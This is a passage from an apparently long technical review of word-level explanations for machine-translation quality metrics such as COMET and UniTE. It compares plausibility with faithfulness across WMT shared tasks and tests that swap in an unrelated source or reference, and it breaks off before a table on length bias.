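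METEOR rated sentences much less accurately than TransQuest, but its highlights had a much higher AUC. Even with the word-by-word reference, METEOR beat both baselines on AUC, although its sentence scores were poor. Its lead was far smaller on Recall@K, where METEOR with a full translation had 0.458 and TransQuest with LIME had 0.42. The words that LIME ranked highest were therefore errors nearly as often as those that METEOR ranked highest, and METEOR's advantage was mostly further down the ranking.

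### What the control proves

Leiter and colleagues conclude that a separate test of faithfulness would be useful when the goal is to understand the model. They also find no correspondence between sentence-level and word-level results, which they see as a further reason for such a test.

They are right that the task doesn't test faithfulness, but the stronger argument is that its measures never compare an entry's word values with its own sentence scores. A team could therefore have submitted TransQuest's sentence scores with METEOR's word values. On Romanian–English, this entry would have had a sentence correlation of 0.90, the same as CLIP-UMD's, and an AUC of 0.826, higher than CLIP-UMD's 0.73. The task's measures would not have revealed that the entry's word values explained nothing about its sentence scores.

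The lack of correspondence is weaker evidence, because sentence correlation and AUC both measure agreement with people. They can differ even if every explanation is faithful, for instance when a metric relies on sentence length. They can also match when no explanation is faithful, as when TransQuest's scores are paired with METEOR's word values.

METEOR with SHAP also differs from TransQuest with LIME in both the metric and the explanation method, so the gap between them could come from either. More controlled comparisons are possible with the Romanian–English figures:

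| What stays the same | What changes | AUC | Sentence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransQuest | LIME → HeyTUDa's gradients | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| SHAP | XMoverScore → METEOR with a full translation | 0.67 → 0.826 | 0.70 → 0.701 |
| METEOR and SHAP | word-by-word → full translation | 0.752 → 0.826 | 0.397 → 0.701 |

Changing the explanation method for TransQuest makes a modest difference. When SHAP is used for both METEOR and XMoverScore, METEOR's highlights are far more plausible, although the two metrics rate sentences about equally well. One likely reason is that METEOR is close to a sum over matched words, so removing a word has a clear effect, whereas in XMoverScore it also changes the embeddings of neighbouring words. If so, METEOR is easier to explain by deletion, but this is not evidence against the explanation of either metric.

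The last row is the most tightly controlled comparison because only the reference changes. Sentence correlation and AUC rise together there and in another language pair, where METEOR's AUC rises from 0.670 to 0.754 and its sentence correlation from 0.318 to 0.581. This goes against the claim that there is no correspondence. A better reference improves both the scores and the highlights of the same metric, as one would expect when both depend on the same word matches.

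The control shows that a metric with worse sentence scores can have more plausible highlights. It does not show that LIME misrepresents TransQuest or that SHAP misrepresents METEOR. METEOR's highlights may well be more faithful than TransQuest's, since they describe a simple calculation. Finding out would require explaining both metrics with both methods and then applying the correction test. For METEOR, the expected answer could be worked out from its formula.

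### The WMT 2022 competition

The following year, WMT made explainable QE part of its own annual competition. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) describes stricter rules. Entrants could not train on real or synthetic word labels, which excluded NICT-Kyoto's approach. But the evaluation did not measure faithfulness. Under the rules of WMT's *Task 2*, entries were ranked only by agreement with human word labels, with Recall@K as the main measure. The leaderboard could show sentence correlations, but they did not affect the ranking.

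The organisers again assumed that an explanation of a reasonably good QE system's score should indicate the errors. For most language pairs, the labels also reflected the reasons for a rating less directly than Eval4NLP's did. Five pairs used post-editing, and three used MQM error spans. When a translation omitted something, the rule was to label the next word as an error, so an explanation could lose points for not highlighting a correct word.

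Three teams entered. The table gives Recall@K for the two that covered most of the nine pairs, along with the organisers' baselines, one of which applied LIME to a QE model called OpenKiwi:

| Language pair | IST-Unbabel | HW-TSC | OpenKiwi with LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.417 | 0.363 |
| English–Japanese | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| English–Marathi | 0.317 | 0.280 | 0.194 | 0.167 |
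| English–Russian | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.135 | 0.148 |
| English–German | 0.365 | 0.252 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| English–Yoruba | 0.234 | – | 0.111 | 0.144 |
| Khmer–English | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Pashto–English | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.614 |
| Chinese–English | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.093 |

LIME was significantly better than random values for only two language pairs, Czech and Japanese, and worse than random for four. Zerva and colleagues take this as a warning that a standard explanation method applied to a fairly good QE model may not give plausible explanations.

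They also suggest, contrary to the 2021 finding, that good sentence scores and good highlights go together, because the winning systems did badly on both for Yoruba and well on both for Khmer. But random values scored 0.565 for Khmer and only 0.144 for Yoruba, so most of the difference in Recall@K between the two languages reflects how many words were labelled as errors. The largest improvement over random values, from 0.093 to 0.379, was for Chinese–English, which had some of the lowest sentence correlations. Chinese–English also had the largest improvement as a share of what was possible, at 32%, compared with 28% for Khmer.

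IST-Unbabel won most language pairs with a revised method. It multiplied the attention weights by the size of the sentence score's gradient with respect to the value vectors, instead of by the size of the vectors themselves. This brings the explanation closer to the score, because a head that the score does not respond to now gets a value near zero. But the revision hardly changed the results in the team's own tests on the five pairs with direct assessments. With the same encoder, the average of AUC, average precision and Recall@K was 0.562 for the 2021 method and 0.563 for the new one. Most of the progress came from choosing and combining heads by plausibility. The average rose to 0.588 when Rei and colleagues averaged the five heads that agreed best with word labels on development data, chosen from the encoder's 384 (24 layers with 16 heads each).

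HW-TSC, a team from Huawei and Nanjing University, ranked first for Khmer and Pashto with a method that does not explain or need a sentence score. The team used an encoder to compare each translated word's embedding with those of the source words, and marked the words whose best match was poor.

### Later competitions

In 2023, WMT's QE competition added a track in which systems had to find error spans and their severity, to encourage more explainable metrics. According to the 2024 survey by Leiter and colleagues, some entrants prompted GPT-4 and others trained models on word-level labels, which the 2022 rules had forbidden. One of the two winning teams also used translations from DeepL and Google Translate as references when their estimated quality was high enough, much as the METEOR control used machine-made references. Comparing the spans with human ones still tests plausibility. The survey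 counts only the 2021 and 2022 competitions as continuing the original idea of explaining a sentence score by its words, and it reports no faithfulness test for the error spans either.

The faithfulness score in *Remedy-R* (2025) may not fill this gap. *Remedy-R* presents a metric that writes out its reasoning, and a GPT-4 model rates the faithfulness of these explanations from 0 to 100. The GPT-4 judge reads the source, the translation and the explanation, and lowers its rating for invented errors or misquoted words. It does not see the metric's score or test how that score responds to changes.

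## COMET and UniTE

After winning most language pairs in the 2022 competition, members of the IST-Unbabel team turned from quality estimation to metrics that also use a reference. In *The Inside Story*, Rei and colleagues hypothesize that COMET and UniTE base their sentence scores on information about individual wrong words. They compare attributions with error spans marked by experts and conclude that both metrics use such information. This comparison measures plausibility, as in the competitions, but two other experiments in the study bear more directly on faithfulness. One uses an encoder that had no metric training, and the other uses deliberately inserted errors.

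### From words to a score

COMET's encoder, XLM-R, has 24 layers in the version that Rei and colleagues explain. COMET mixes each token's embeddings from all the layers with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ and a learned scale $\mu$, then averages over the $n$ tokens of the translation:

$$e_j=\mu\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,e_j^{(\ell)},\qquad h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j$$

The source and the reference go through the same steps to give $s$ and $r$. COMET then joins $h$, $r$, and the products and differences of $h$ with both $s$ and $r$ into one vector. Rei and colleagues (2020) left $s$ itself out of this vector because adding it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and then by a negligible amount. Each of the vector's six parts has 1,024 numbers, so the regression layers receive 6,144 numbers, which they reduce to 3,072, then 1,024, and then the score. These layers have about 22 million parameters.

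The averaging affects what we can learn from a highlight. Suppose that in one of the 1,024 dimensions a two-word translation has the values 0.2 and 0.8, while its reference has 0.5 and 0.5. Neither translated word matches, yet both averages are 0.5, so $|h-r|$ is 0 in that dimension. Conversely, when a translation repeats a word, every token may have a good match in the reference, but the repetition can still shift the average.

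UniTE computes its score from the embedding at the first position of the joined text, so a translated word can affect the score only through attention. In COMET, a word's own embedding goes into the average even if no other token attends to it.

For a fair comparison, Rei and colleagues trained their own UniTE with the same encoder and the same million or so direct assessments as COMET. They dropped Wan and colleagues' blocking of attention links, which had brought no clear benefit in preliminary tests, so source and translation can interact freely. The two metrics are about equally good. COMET's correlation with expert MQM scores ranges from 0.30 to 0.45, depending on the language pair and the type of text. Rei and colleagues base their hypothesis on such correlations, but even at 0.45, COMET's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the experts' scores.

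### Four attributions

Rei and colleagues test four ways of assigning a number to each translated token $j$:

- Embedding alignment is the token's highest cosine similarity to any token of the reference, the source or both: $\max_i \cos(e_j, r_i)$ in the case of the reference. The method comes from the HW-TSC competition entry, which Tao (2022), in *CrossQE*, describes.
- The gradient norm is $\lVert\partial f/\partial x_j\rVert_2$, where $f$ is the score and $x_j$ is the token's embedding before it enters the encoder.
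- Attention is the weight $a_{ij}$ that a head places on the token, averaged over the tokens $i$ that attend to it.
- Attention times gradient multiplies the attention weights by $\lVert\partial f/\partial v_j\rVert_2$, the size of the score's gradient for the token's value vector in that head.

They cover different parts of the path from the word to the score:

| Attribution | Part of the path it covers | What it leaves out |
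|---|---|---|
| Embedding alignment | the encoder | COMET's averaging, or UniTE's first position; the regression layers |
| Gradient norm | the whole path | the effect of any change larger than a tiny one |
| Attention | the weights in a few heads | the value vectors, the other heads and everything after them |
| Attention times gradient | a few heads and the path from there to the score | the layers below those heads |

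Although the gradient norm covers the whole path, COMET's averaging limits what it can reveal. Since the score depends on the token embeddings only through their average,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}=\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

for every token. At this point, a wrong date and a correct article have exactly the same gradient. Any difference between their gradient norms arises further down, from how strongly the encoder passes on a change in each word.

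Attention times gradient has a different oddity. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient for a value vector is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

This already contains the attention weights. Multiplying by them again counts them twice and favours tokens that receive a lot of attention.

None of the four methods shows whether a word raised or lowered the score. A reversed COMET that outputs $1-f$ would give the worst translations the highest scores. Its similarities and attention weights would be the same as COMET's, and its gradients would differ in direction but not size. All four methods would therefore give both metrics the same highlights and the same AUC.

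### Agreement with expert labels

The test data are about 47,000 translations of news and TED talks from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. The table shows AUC and Recall@K, averaged over the three language pairs. Alignment uses the reference for COMET and whatever other texts UniTE receives:

| Attribution | UniTE, source and reference | UniTE, reference only | COMET |
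|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding alignment | 0.646 / 0.309 | 0.653 / 0.314 | 0.679 / 0.352 |
| Gradient norm | 0.606 / 0.257 | 0.609 / 0.261 | 0.582 / 0.250 |
| Attention | 0.659 / 0.342 | 0.653 / 0.301 | 0.608 / 0.268 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.693 / 0.351 | 0.684 / 0.351 | 0.669 / 0.295 |

The highlights are moderately plausible, with a best AUC of 0.693. Recall@K is harder to judge because Rei and colleagues report no random baseline.

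They expected the best method to depend on the architecture, since UniTE links the texts through attention and COMET compares separate embeddings. The results mostly support this. But COMET's overall AUC is higher with alignment only because of Chinese–English, where alignment has 0.696 and attention times gradient has 0.633. For German and Russian, attention times gradient has the higher AUC. Only Recall@K is higher with alignment in all three language pairs.

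The gradient norm had the lowest AUC of the four attributions for every metric, even though it is the only one that covers the whole path to the score. In the student test of Fernandes and colleagues, it was among the most useful attributions for teaching a model to imitate a QE metric. Its low AUC here is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it as an explanation of the score.

### How the best heads were found

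For both attention methods, Rei and colleagues average the explanations of the "top 5 heads". *The Inside Story* doesn't specify how they ranked the heads, but it cites the 2021 competition entry of Treviso and colleagues and the 2022 entry of Rei and colleagues, both of which relied on human word labels. In the 2021 entry, the best head reached an AUC of 0.79 on Romanian–English validation data, compared with 0.74 for the average of all heads in its layer. Some heads in other layers scored as low as 0.39.

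If Rei and colleagues did the same in 2023, human labels helped to choose the explanation. With thousands of sentences, a head that agrees with human labels will probably agree with them on new sentences too, so the AUC need not be a statistical fluke. But the procedure favors plausibility, not faithfulness, as does the choice of layer in the QE experiments of Fomicheva and colleagues. It also gives the attention methods an advantage over the gradient norm, which involves no choice of heads. Treviso and colleagues themselves describe attention weights as plausible but not always faithful explanations.

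Selecting heads for faithfulness would mean switching off one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the metric's scores most. The AUC would probably be lower, but it would be computed from heads known to affect the score.

### Similar highlights without metric training

XLM-R learned to fill in missing words in text from many languages before anyone trained it on translation ratings. In an appendix, Rei and colleagues apply embedding alignment to this original encoder and compare it with COMET's:

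| Tokens compared with | AUC, XLM-R | AUC, COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| Reference | 0.664 | 0.679 |
| Source and reference | 0.657 | 0.669 |

They conclude that metric training changes the embeddings so that they align better with translation errors. The improvement is consistent but small. With the reference, XLM-R's AUC is 0.664, or 0.164 above chance, and COMET's is 0.179 above chance, so more than 90% of COMET's agreement with human labels was present before metric training. XLM-R's AUC is also higher than that of three of the four attributions for UniTE with source and reference.

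Similar AUC values don't guarantee that the two encoders highlight the same words, and Rei and colleagues don't report how closely the attributions match on individual sentences. Large differences are unlikely, though, because COMET's training changes the encoder slowly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 15 times lower for the encoder than for the regression layers.

XLM-R does not produce a sentence score that its highlights could explain. The highlights mark translated words that have no close counterpart in the reference, and BERTScore's token similarities measure the same thing. Human experts often mark such words as errors, so the highlights are plausible whether or not they explain any metric's score. Connecting them with COMET's score would require showing that the score depends on the same mismatches.

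Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed a general test for this problem. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what those layers had learned. Plain gradients changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. People find the outlines convincing because the object is usually what matters for the classification.

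For COMET, the test would start by randomising the regression layers. Embedding alignment and attention don't use those layers, so every highlight would stay the same while the scores became meaningless. These two methods therefore can't show how heavily COMET penalises one error compared with another. Gradient norms and attention times gradient depend on the regression layers, but how much their rankings would change is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues found that signed rankings from integrated gradients lost all resemblance to the originals almost at once, while rankings by size alone still looked similar. All four attributions for COMET and UniTE are unsigned, so they could look more stable than they should.

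The XLM-R comparison extends the test only partway into the encoder, because it removes the metric training but keeps everything XLM-R had learned about language. A fully random encoder would go further, but it might still do better than chance because identical words in the translation and the reference start from identical embeddings. Checking whether a word occurs in the reference is the closest thing translation has to an edge detector, and METEOR's high AUC in the control experiment shows how plausible such highlights can be.

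Adebayo and colleagues also train networks on shuffled labels and check whether the explanations change. For COMET, this would mean shuffling the human ratings among the translations before training. If the alignment highlights still had an AUC of about 0.66, learning to predict quality would have contributed very little to them.

These checks can wrongly fail a correct explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, the explanations for a trained and an untrained model may both highlight it, and the trained model may really be using it. With several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Similarly, COMET may well lower its score for words without a counterpart in the reference, in which case XLM-R's highlights would be right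 by coincidence. A fairer check would train two metrics from the same encoder, one on ratings that penalize only wrong dates and one on ratings that penalize only wrong negations. Given a translation with both errors, a faithful method would have to highlight different words for the two metrics.

### Inserted errors

Most errors in the MQM data are minor. To see how the explanations handle serious ones, Rei and colleagues took correct Chinese–English translations and damaged them with SMAUG, a tool that generates test data for metrics. This produced 2,609 translations:

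| Error | Translations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 978 | "Vietnam" becomes "Russia" |
| Negation or reversed meaning | 669 | "affect" becomes "benefit" |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 530 | a sentence gains several unrelated phrases |
| Wrong number | 432 | "July 29" becomes "July 2018" |

They then measured the Recall@K of the best attribution for each metric. It was higher than on the MQM data, by up to nearly 30% for some kinds of error. Hallucinations were the easiest errors to find for every metric. COMET's highlights did worse than UniTE's, particularly on errors in negations, names and numbers, and Rei and colleagues infer that COMET doesn't penalize these errors severely enough.

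Some of the differences in Recall@K between kinds of error come from the measure itself. In the hallucination example, the tool added 12 words to a sentence of 14, so random highlights would have an expected Recall@K of 12/26, or 0.46. In the example with the wrong country, only 1 of 11 words is an error, so the expected value is 0.09. High recall on hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that metrics penalize them well.

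The comparison between COMET and UniTE has a different weakness. The explanation method changes along with the metric, since COMET's best attribution is embedding alignment and UniTE's is attention times gradient. Rei and colleagues suggest that because COMET encodes the sentences separately, features such as numbers get similar embeddings in all of them, so alignment will fail to identify mismatches in these features. Even if alignment misses such an error, COMET's score may still reflect it, because the regression layers might respond strongly to a small difference between embeddings.

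A simplified example shows how. The translation is "She postponed the session until Thursday", the reference has "meeting" and "Tuesday", and all other words match perfectly. "Thursday" and "Tuesday" have nearly the same embedding and differ by 0.20 in a dimension that records the day. "Session" and "meeting" differ by 0.75 in a dimension that records style. Averaging over six words divides these differences by six, and invented regression layers multiply the results by 9 and 0.4:

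| Word | Closest match | Cosine similarity | Difference between the averages | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Tuesday | 0.98 | 0.033 | −0.30 |
| session | meeting | 0.80 | 0.125 | −0.05 |

Alignment highlights "session" as the worse match, although "Thursday" lowers the score six times as much. Someone who checked whether the wrong day was highlighted would conclude that the metric had not penalized the error, when in fact it had penalized it heavily.

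Measuring the scores would show which explanation is right for real errors. Rei and colleagues had each translation before and after the damage, so they needed only to run the metric on both and compare the drop with the effect of a harmless edit of the same size. Each error would then fall into one of four groups:

| | Error clearly lowers the score | Error hardly affects the score |
|---|---|---|
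| Highlighted | the highlight points to a real cause | the highlight is plausible but unfaithful |
| Not highlighted | the explainer missed what the metric detected | the metric has a weak spot |

*The Inside Story* reports only the highlights for these translations, so it can't separate the two cases in the bottom row.

An earlier paper, *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022), did measure scores on errors from the same tool. The researchers damaged a reference translation and checked whether the metric scored an independent, correct translation higher than the damaged one. Of the models combined in their competition entry, the COMET model that *The Inside Story* explains had the lowest overall accuracy. Rei and colleagues suspect that metrics that use a reference rely on shared words and so miss small but serious changes.

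This supports the idea that COMET has a real weakness, but the test is demanding. The damaged sentence is almost a copy of the reference, while the correct one may be worded very differently. If a wrong name lowers the score by 0.10 and the different wording lowers it by 0.12, the metric fails the test even though the wrong name lowered its score. The other models in the comparison also differed from COMET in their encoder and training data, and some had been trained on word labels, so COMET's last place can't be attributed to its separate encoding.

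Newer results make that explanation doubtful. COMETKiwi encodes the source and the translation jointly, but in Kalogeros and colleagues' English–Greek test, all five models that embed each sentence separately beat it on dates and numbers. COMETKiwi did much better than those models on verb tense and pronouns. Joint encoding therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric will detect local errors, at least when the metric has no reference. Averaging may be part of COMET's problem, because a single wrong word contributes only one of $n$ embeddings to $h$, while an invented phrase contributes many.

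### A low score with the wrong words highlighted

In one of Rei and colleagues' examples, an English sentence about a couple grabbing a bite to eat at a dog park is translated into German with one major error, the verb "griffen", a literal rendering of "grabbing". COMET's highlights are on correct words. Its score for the translation is 0.68, below its English–German average of 0.86. Rei and colleagues comment that this low score is "faithful" to the explanation, even though experts would disagree with it.

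A faithful explanation can highlight correct words, but only if those words lowered the score. Rei and colleagues show only that a low score appears alongside some words highlighted in red. They could say the same if entirely different words had been highlighted, or if XLM-R had supplied the highlights.

There is probably a weaker link between the amount of red and the score, because sentences with many poorly matched tokens tend to be worse translations and so should tend to get lower COMET scores and more red. The amount of red would then be a rough guide to the score, but it wouldn't show that these particular words caused it. A correction test would be more informative for the dog-park sentence. If rewording the highlighted phrases raised the score a great deal and correcting "griffen" barely changed it, the highlights would be faithful and the mistake would be in COMET's score. If most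 of the improvement came from correcting "griffen", the explanation would be wrong.

### The regression layers

Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how COMET's regression layers combine the sentence embeddings. They add that their gradient-based explanations take the whole network into account and that earlier work had found such explanations faithful. This does little to support the main result for COMET, which comes from embedding alignment, a method that uses no gradients and stops before the regression layers. The gradient norm is computed through those layers, but it had the lowest AUC, so the explanations most likely to be faithful are not the ones that support the conclusion about errors.

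*Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) reports that when a standard COMET model computes its score from an earlier encoder layer, the correlation with the final score is only 0.15 at layer 1, 0.65 at layer 5 and 0.80 at layer 11. Much of the final ranking is therefore in place halfway through the encoder. This could help in choosing where to apply an attribution method, though the correlations don't show which words are responsible for the score.

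*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings: Semantic Relevance Doesn't Help with MT Evaluation* (2025) turns a range of encoders into 18 COMET models, half with a reference and half without, and finds that encoders that are better at capturing similar meaning don't make better metrics. This suggests that training extracts something other than similarity, and it is another reason for caution with alignment highlights. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, study the metric from the outside, for example by giving it empty translations or text in the wrong language. None of the three papers traces a word's effect through the regression layers.

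COMET's averaging offers a fairly cheap way to do that. Take a translated token $j$ and its closest match in the reference, $i$. Replace the token's embedding with that of its match, leave all other embeddings as they are, and run only the regression layers again:

$$G_j=f\!\left(h+\frac{r_i-e_j}{n},\,s,\,r\right)-f(h,\,s,\,r)$$

This is a correction test on embeddings instead of words. In the simplified example, it gives 0.30 for "Thursday" and 0.05 for "session", the reverse of the order that alignment suggests. Unlike all four attributions, $G_j$ has a sign, and randomising the regression layers would change it. However, the closest match is sometimes the wrong word, and the other embeddings still carry traces of the original error because the encoder had already mixed "Thursday" into its neighbours. Correcting the word itself and rerunning the whole metric would show how much those traces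 matter.

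## Influences that highlights on the translation do not show

COMET reads the source, the translation and a reference, but its highlights usually appear only on the translation. Its score can therefore change a great deal even when the translation stays the same. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured this effect in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They took 6,902 correct translations from ACES, Amrhein and colleagues' collection of correct and incorrect translations, and scored each one three times. The first score used the translation's own source and reference. For the second, they replaced only the source with that of a random sentence from the same language pair, and for the third, they replaced only the reference in the same way.

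COMET's average score fell from 0.8816 to 0.8399 when the source was replaced with an unrelated one, and to 0.4462 when the reference was replaced instead, a drop about ten times as large. The two replacements had more similar effects on XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24, which also use the source, translation and reference. XCOMET-XXL is a later metric related to COMET and also trained to mark error spans. MetricX-24 is a Google metric whose scores run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

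| Metric | Original | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Reference effect ÷ source effect | Translations for which the reference mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8816 | 0.8399 | 0.4462 | 10.4 | 99.5% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.8456 | 0.4381 | 0.2356 | 1.5 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24 | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 | 74.9% |

For COMET, the ratio was at least 8 in all 14 translation directions. MetricX-24's results differed between translations into and out of English, which its average does not show. For translations into English, an unrelated reference worsened the score by 13.6 points and an unrelated source by 8.1. For translations out of English, the two effects were practically equal, at 10.7 and 10.8 points. MetricX-24 may rely more on whichever text is in English, but Gain and colleagues note that testing this would require language pairs without English.

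### The same words with different values

Additivity shows where such a change can go. Let $r$ be the right reference, $\tilde r$ the unrelated one, $x$ the translation and $x'$ the empty baseline. The source stays fixed. Subtracting one additive explanation from the other gives

$$\sum_i\phi_i(r)-\sum_i\phi_i(\tilde r)=\bigl[f(x,r)-f(x,\tilde r)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x',r)-f(x',\tilde r)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the drop in the table, 0.435 on average for COMET. The second is the corresponding drop for an empty translation, which Gain and colleagues did not measure. Suppose the empty translation scores 0.35 with either reference. The word values then sum to 0.53 with the right reference and to 0.10 with the unrelated one, although the words are identical. If the baseline instead fell as much as the score, the word values would have the same sum with either reference, and the whole drop would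 be in the baseline, which highlights do not show.

Both sets of values can be faithful. "Tuesday" may add a lot to the score when the reference also has "Tuesday", and very little when the reference is about football. A word's value depends on the source and reference as well as the word itself, so it can't be a fixed property of the translation.

Embedding alignment, which Rei and colleagues found most plausible for COMET when it used the reference, does respond to the swap, because most words lose their close match. But highlights usually rank the words within one sentence, and that ranking doesn't change if all the similarities fall by the same amount. Attention weights can't show a general drop either, because they always total 1.

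The usual tests would miss all of this. AUC is undefined for a correct translation, and there are no errors for a correction test to fix. The edits most likely to raise COMET's score from 0.4462 would bring the translation closer to the unrelated reference, making it wrong.

### How much the swap proves

Gain and colleagues argue that the source should matter more to a metric than the reference does, because adequacy, the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source, is a relation to the source. All three metrics fall short of that standard on average, though one can reject the standard and still accept the measurements. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports that older metrics that use a reference beat large language models at scoring individual segments, so relying on a reference can evidently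 help a metric match human judgments. Gain and colleagues make no claim about attribution, and for attribution it doesn't matter whether this reliance is a fault. The reference influences the score either way, and highlights on the translation don't show that influence separately.

The size of the influence is less certain. The design is fair in one respect, because the translation still matches either the reference or the source after each swap. But an unrelated reference is an extreme change, and metrics are trained on translations paired with the correct reference. The score therefore partly reflects how the network reacts to unfamiliar input, as it does with the cut-up sentences in a deletion test.

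A study of speech translation shows how misleading this can be. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, wanted to know whether automatic transcripts could stand in for a missing source text. As a lower bound, they shuffled the correct transcripts so that each translation had the wrong source. They also tried variants of the metrics that use no source at all. The table shows how closely the resulting scores correlated with the normal ones on two test sets:

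| Metric | Wrong source | No source |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.984 and 0.982 | 0.988 and 0.986 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.585 and 0.508 | 0.941 and 0.915 |

Giving MetricX-24 a wrong source changed its scores far more than giving it no source. Swapping in a wrong source therefore mostly measures how the metric reacts to a contradiction between the texts, not how much the source contributes to an ordinary score. The same may well be true of the reference, so COMET's drop of 0.435 doesn't mean that half of a normal COMET score comes from the reference.

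COMET's figures also fit those of Gain and colleagues, because a correlation ignores any penalty that is the same for every sentence, and the score drops they found with a wrong source cluster closely around 0.04. Cettolo and colleagues suspect that COMET learned to give the source a much smaller weight than the reference. Overlap between the texts could also contribute, since the reference already conveys nearly everything in the source and COMET may lose little when only the source is wrong. Gain and colleagues never replaced both texts at once, which would have shown how much the effects of replacing each one overlap.

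Milder changes support the same conclusion. Amrhein and colleagues made the reference ambiguous in some of their examples, so that only the source showed which translation was right. Metrics that use a reference often failed on these examples. Most of those that seemed not to use the source strongly favored one of the two readings instead of choosing at random. In another set, the reference lacked the clause that settled the meaning. Restoring that clause in the source helped metrics that use a reference less than it helped most metrics that don't.

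For word attribution, the most useful swap would replace one correct reference with another. With the simplified word-matching metric, "postponed" lost its value when the reference used "moved" instead, so a translator should not treat a highlight on such a word as a judgement of it. None of these studies explained a learned metric's scores against two good references, so we still don't know how much its word values vary between them.

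### Scores from part of the input

In 2020, long before the swap test, Sun and colleagues argued that the success of QE models built on pretrained encoders was overstated, because a model could achieve much of its performance from only the source or only the translation. They saw this as a flaw in the datasets. *Ensemble Fine-tuned mBERT for Translation Quality Estimation* (2021) reported a similar result from that year's WMT competition, where its models remained competitive without the source, particularly for English–German, Sinhala–English and Nepalese–English.

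*PreQuEL* (2022), on predicting quality before the translation exists, got even better results from partial input than Sun and colleagues did, but interprets them differently. The paper suggests that a QE model may learn how a particular translation system behaves and so predict from the source where it will fail, which makes the translation largely redundant. To prevent this, *PreQuEL* proposes training and testing on the output of several systems, and adding translations of unrelated sentences so that a model has to check the source. Both groups agree that a QE system shouldn't ignore part of its input.

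A metric given only part of the input can still agree fairly well with human scores. The 2024 WMT metrics competition included three "sentinel" metrics, which were trained on human ratings but given only the translation, only the source or only the reference. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranks the competition's metrics by four measures of agreement with human scores. The translation-only sentinel ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the measure. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th on three measures and 13th on the fourth.

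A metric that uses only the source sentence can partly predict translation quality because some sentences are harder to translate than others. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) explains that predicting difficulty helps a metric when a test compares translations of different sources. When the test compares translations of the same source, a source-only metric gives them all the same score, so predicting difficulty doesn't help.

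A source-only metric gives the same score when a translated word is deleted or corrected, so every translated word has a value of exactly 0. Embedding alignment could still produce plausible highlights for such a metric, as it did for XLM-R before any metric training. A real QE model presumably combines a guess about how hard the source is to translate with some evidence from the translation. Faithful highlights on the translated words can show only that evidence.

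Language models that act as judges depend on their inputs unevenly too. Gain and colleagues did not run their swap on such judges and rely on Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, who prompted several models, now old, with different combinations of texts. For GPT-3.5 on English–German, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.181 with the translation alone, 0.212 with the source added, 0.284 with the reference added and 0.255 with both. Huang and colleagues turned these figures into Shapley values, treating the two added texts as players:

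$$\phi_{\text{ref}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.284-0.181)+(0.255-0.212)\bigr]=0.073$$

$$\phi_{\text{src}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.212-0.181)+(0.255-0.284)\bigr]=0.001$$

The source helped when there was no reference and did harm when there was one, so on average it added almost nothing. However, these values measure how much each text contributes to the judge's agreement with people, not to the score of any sentence. A text could change every score considerably without improving the agreement.

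### Length and language

A translation's length affects its score, but this effect doesn't belong to any particular word. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested the effect with professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treat as free of errors. They scored the first segment of a document, usually one or two sentences, then the first two together, and so on up to five. In every language, every QE metric they tried gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores from the reference-free version of MetricX-24 dropped by 4.0 to 8.0 points and those from COMETKiwi by 1.5 to 5.6. One minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points on the same scale.

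Some drop in score for longer texts would be reasonable, because an MQM score adds up errors. A metric that always assigns some probability to errors should predict a larger total for a longer text. Zhang and colleagues consider the drops too large for this explanation. MetricX-24's training data contains few long texts without errors, and the metric seems to have learned to associate length with errors. Training a version to predict errors per unit of length instead of the total reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments. Giving the metric a reference translation also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

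The effect is much smaller when only the wording gets longer. For a second experiment, the researchers collected 1,759 pairs of paraphrased translations, one shorter and one longer, that two bilingual annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter one half the time:
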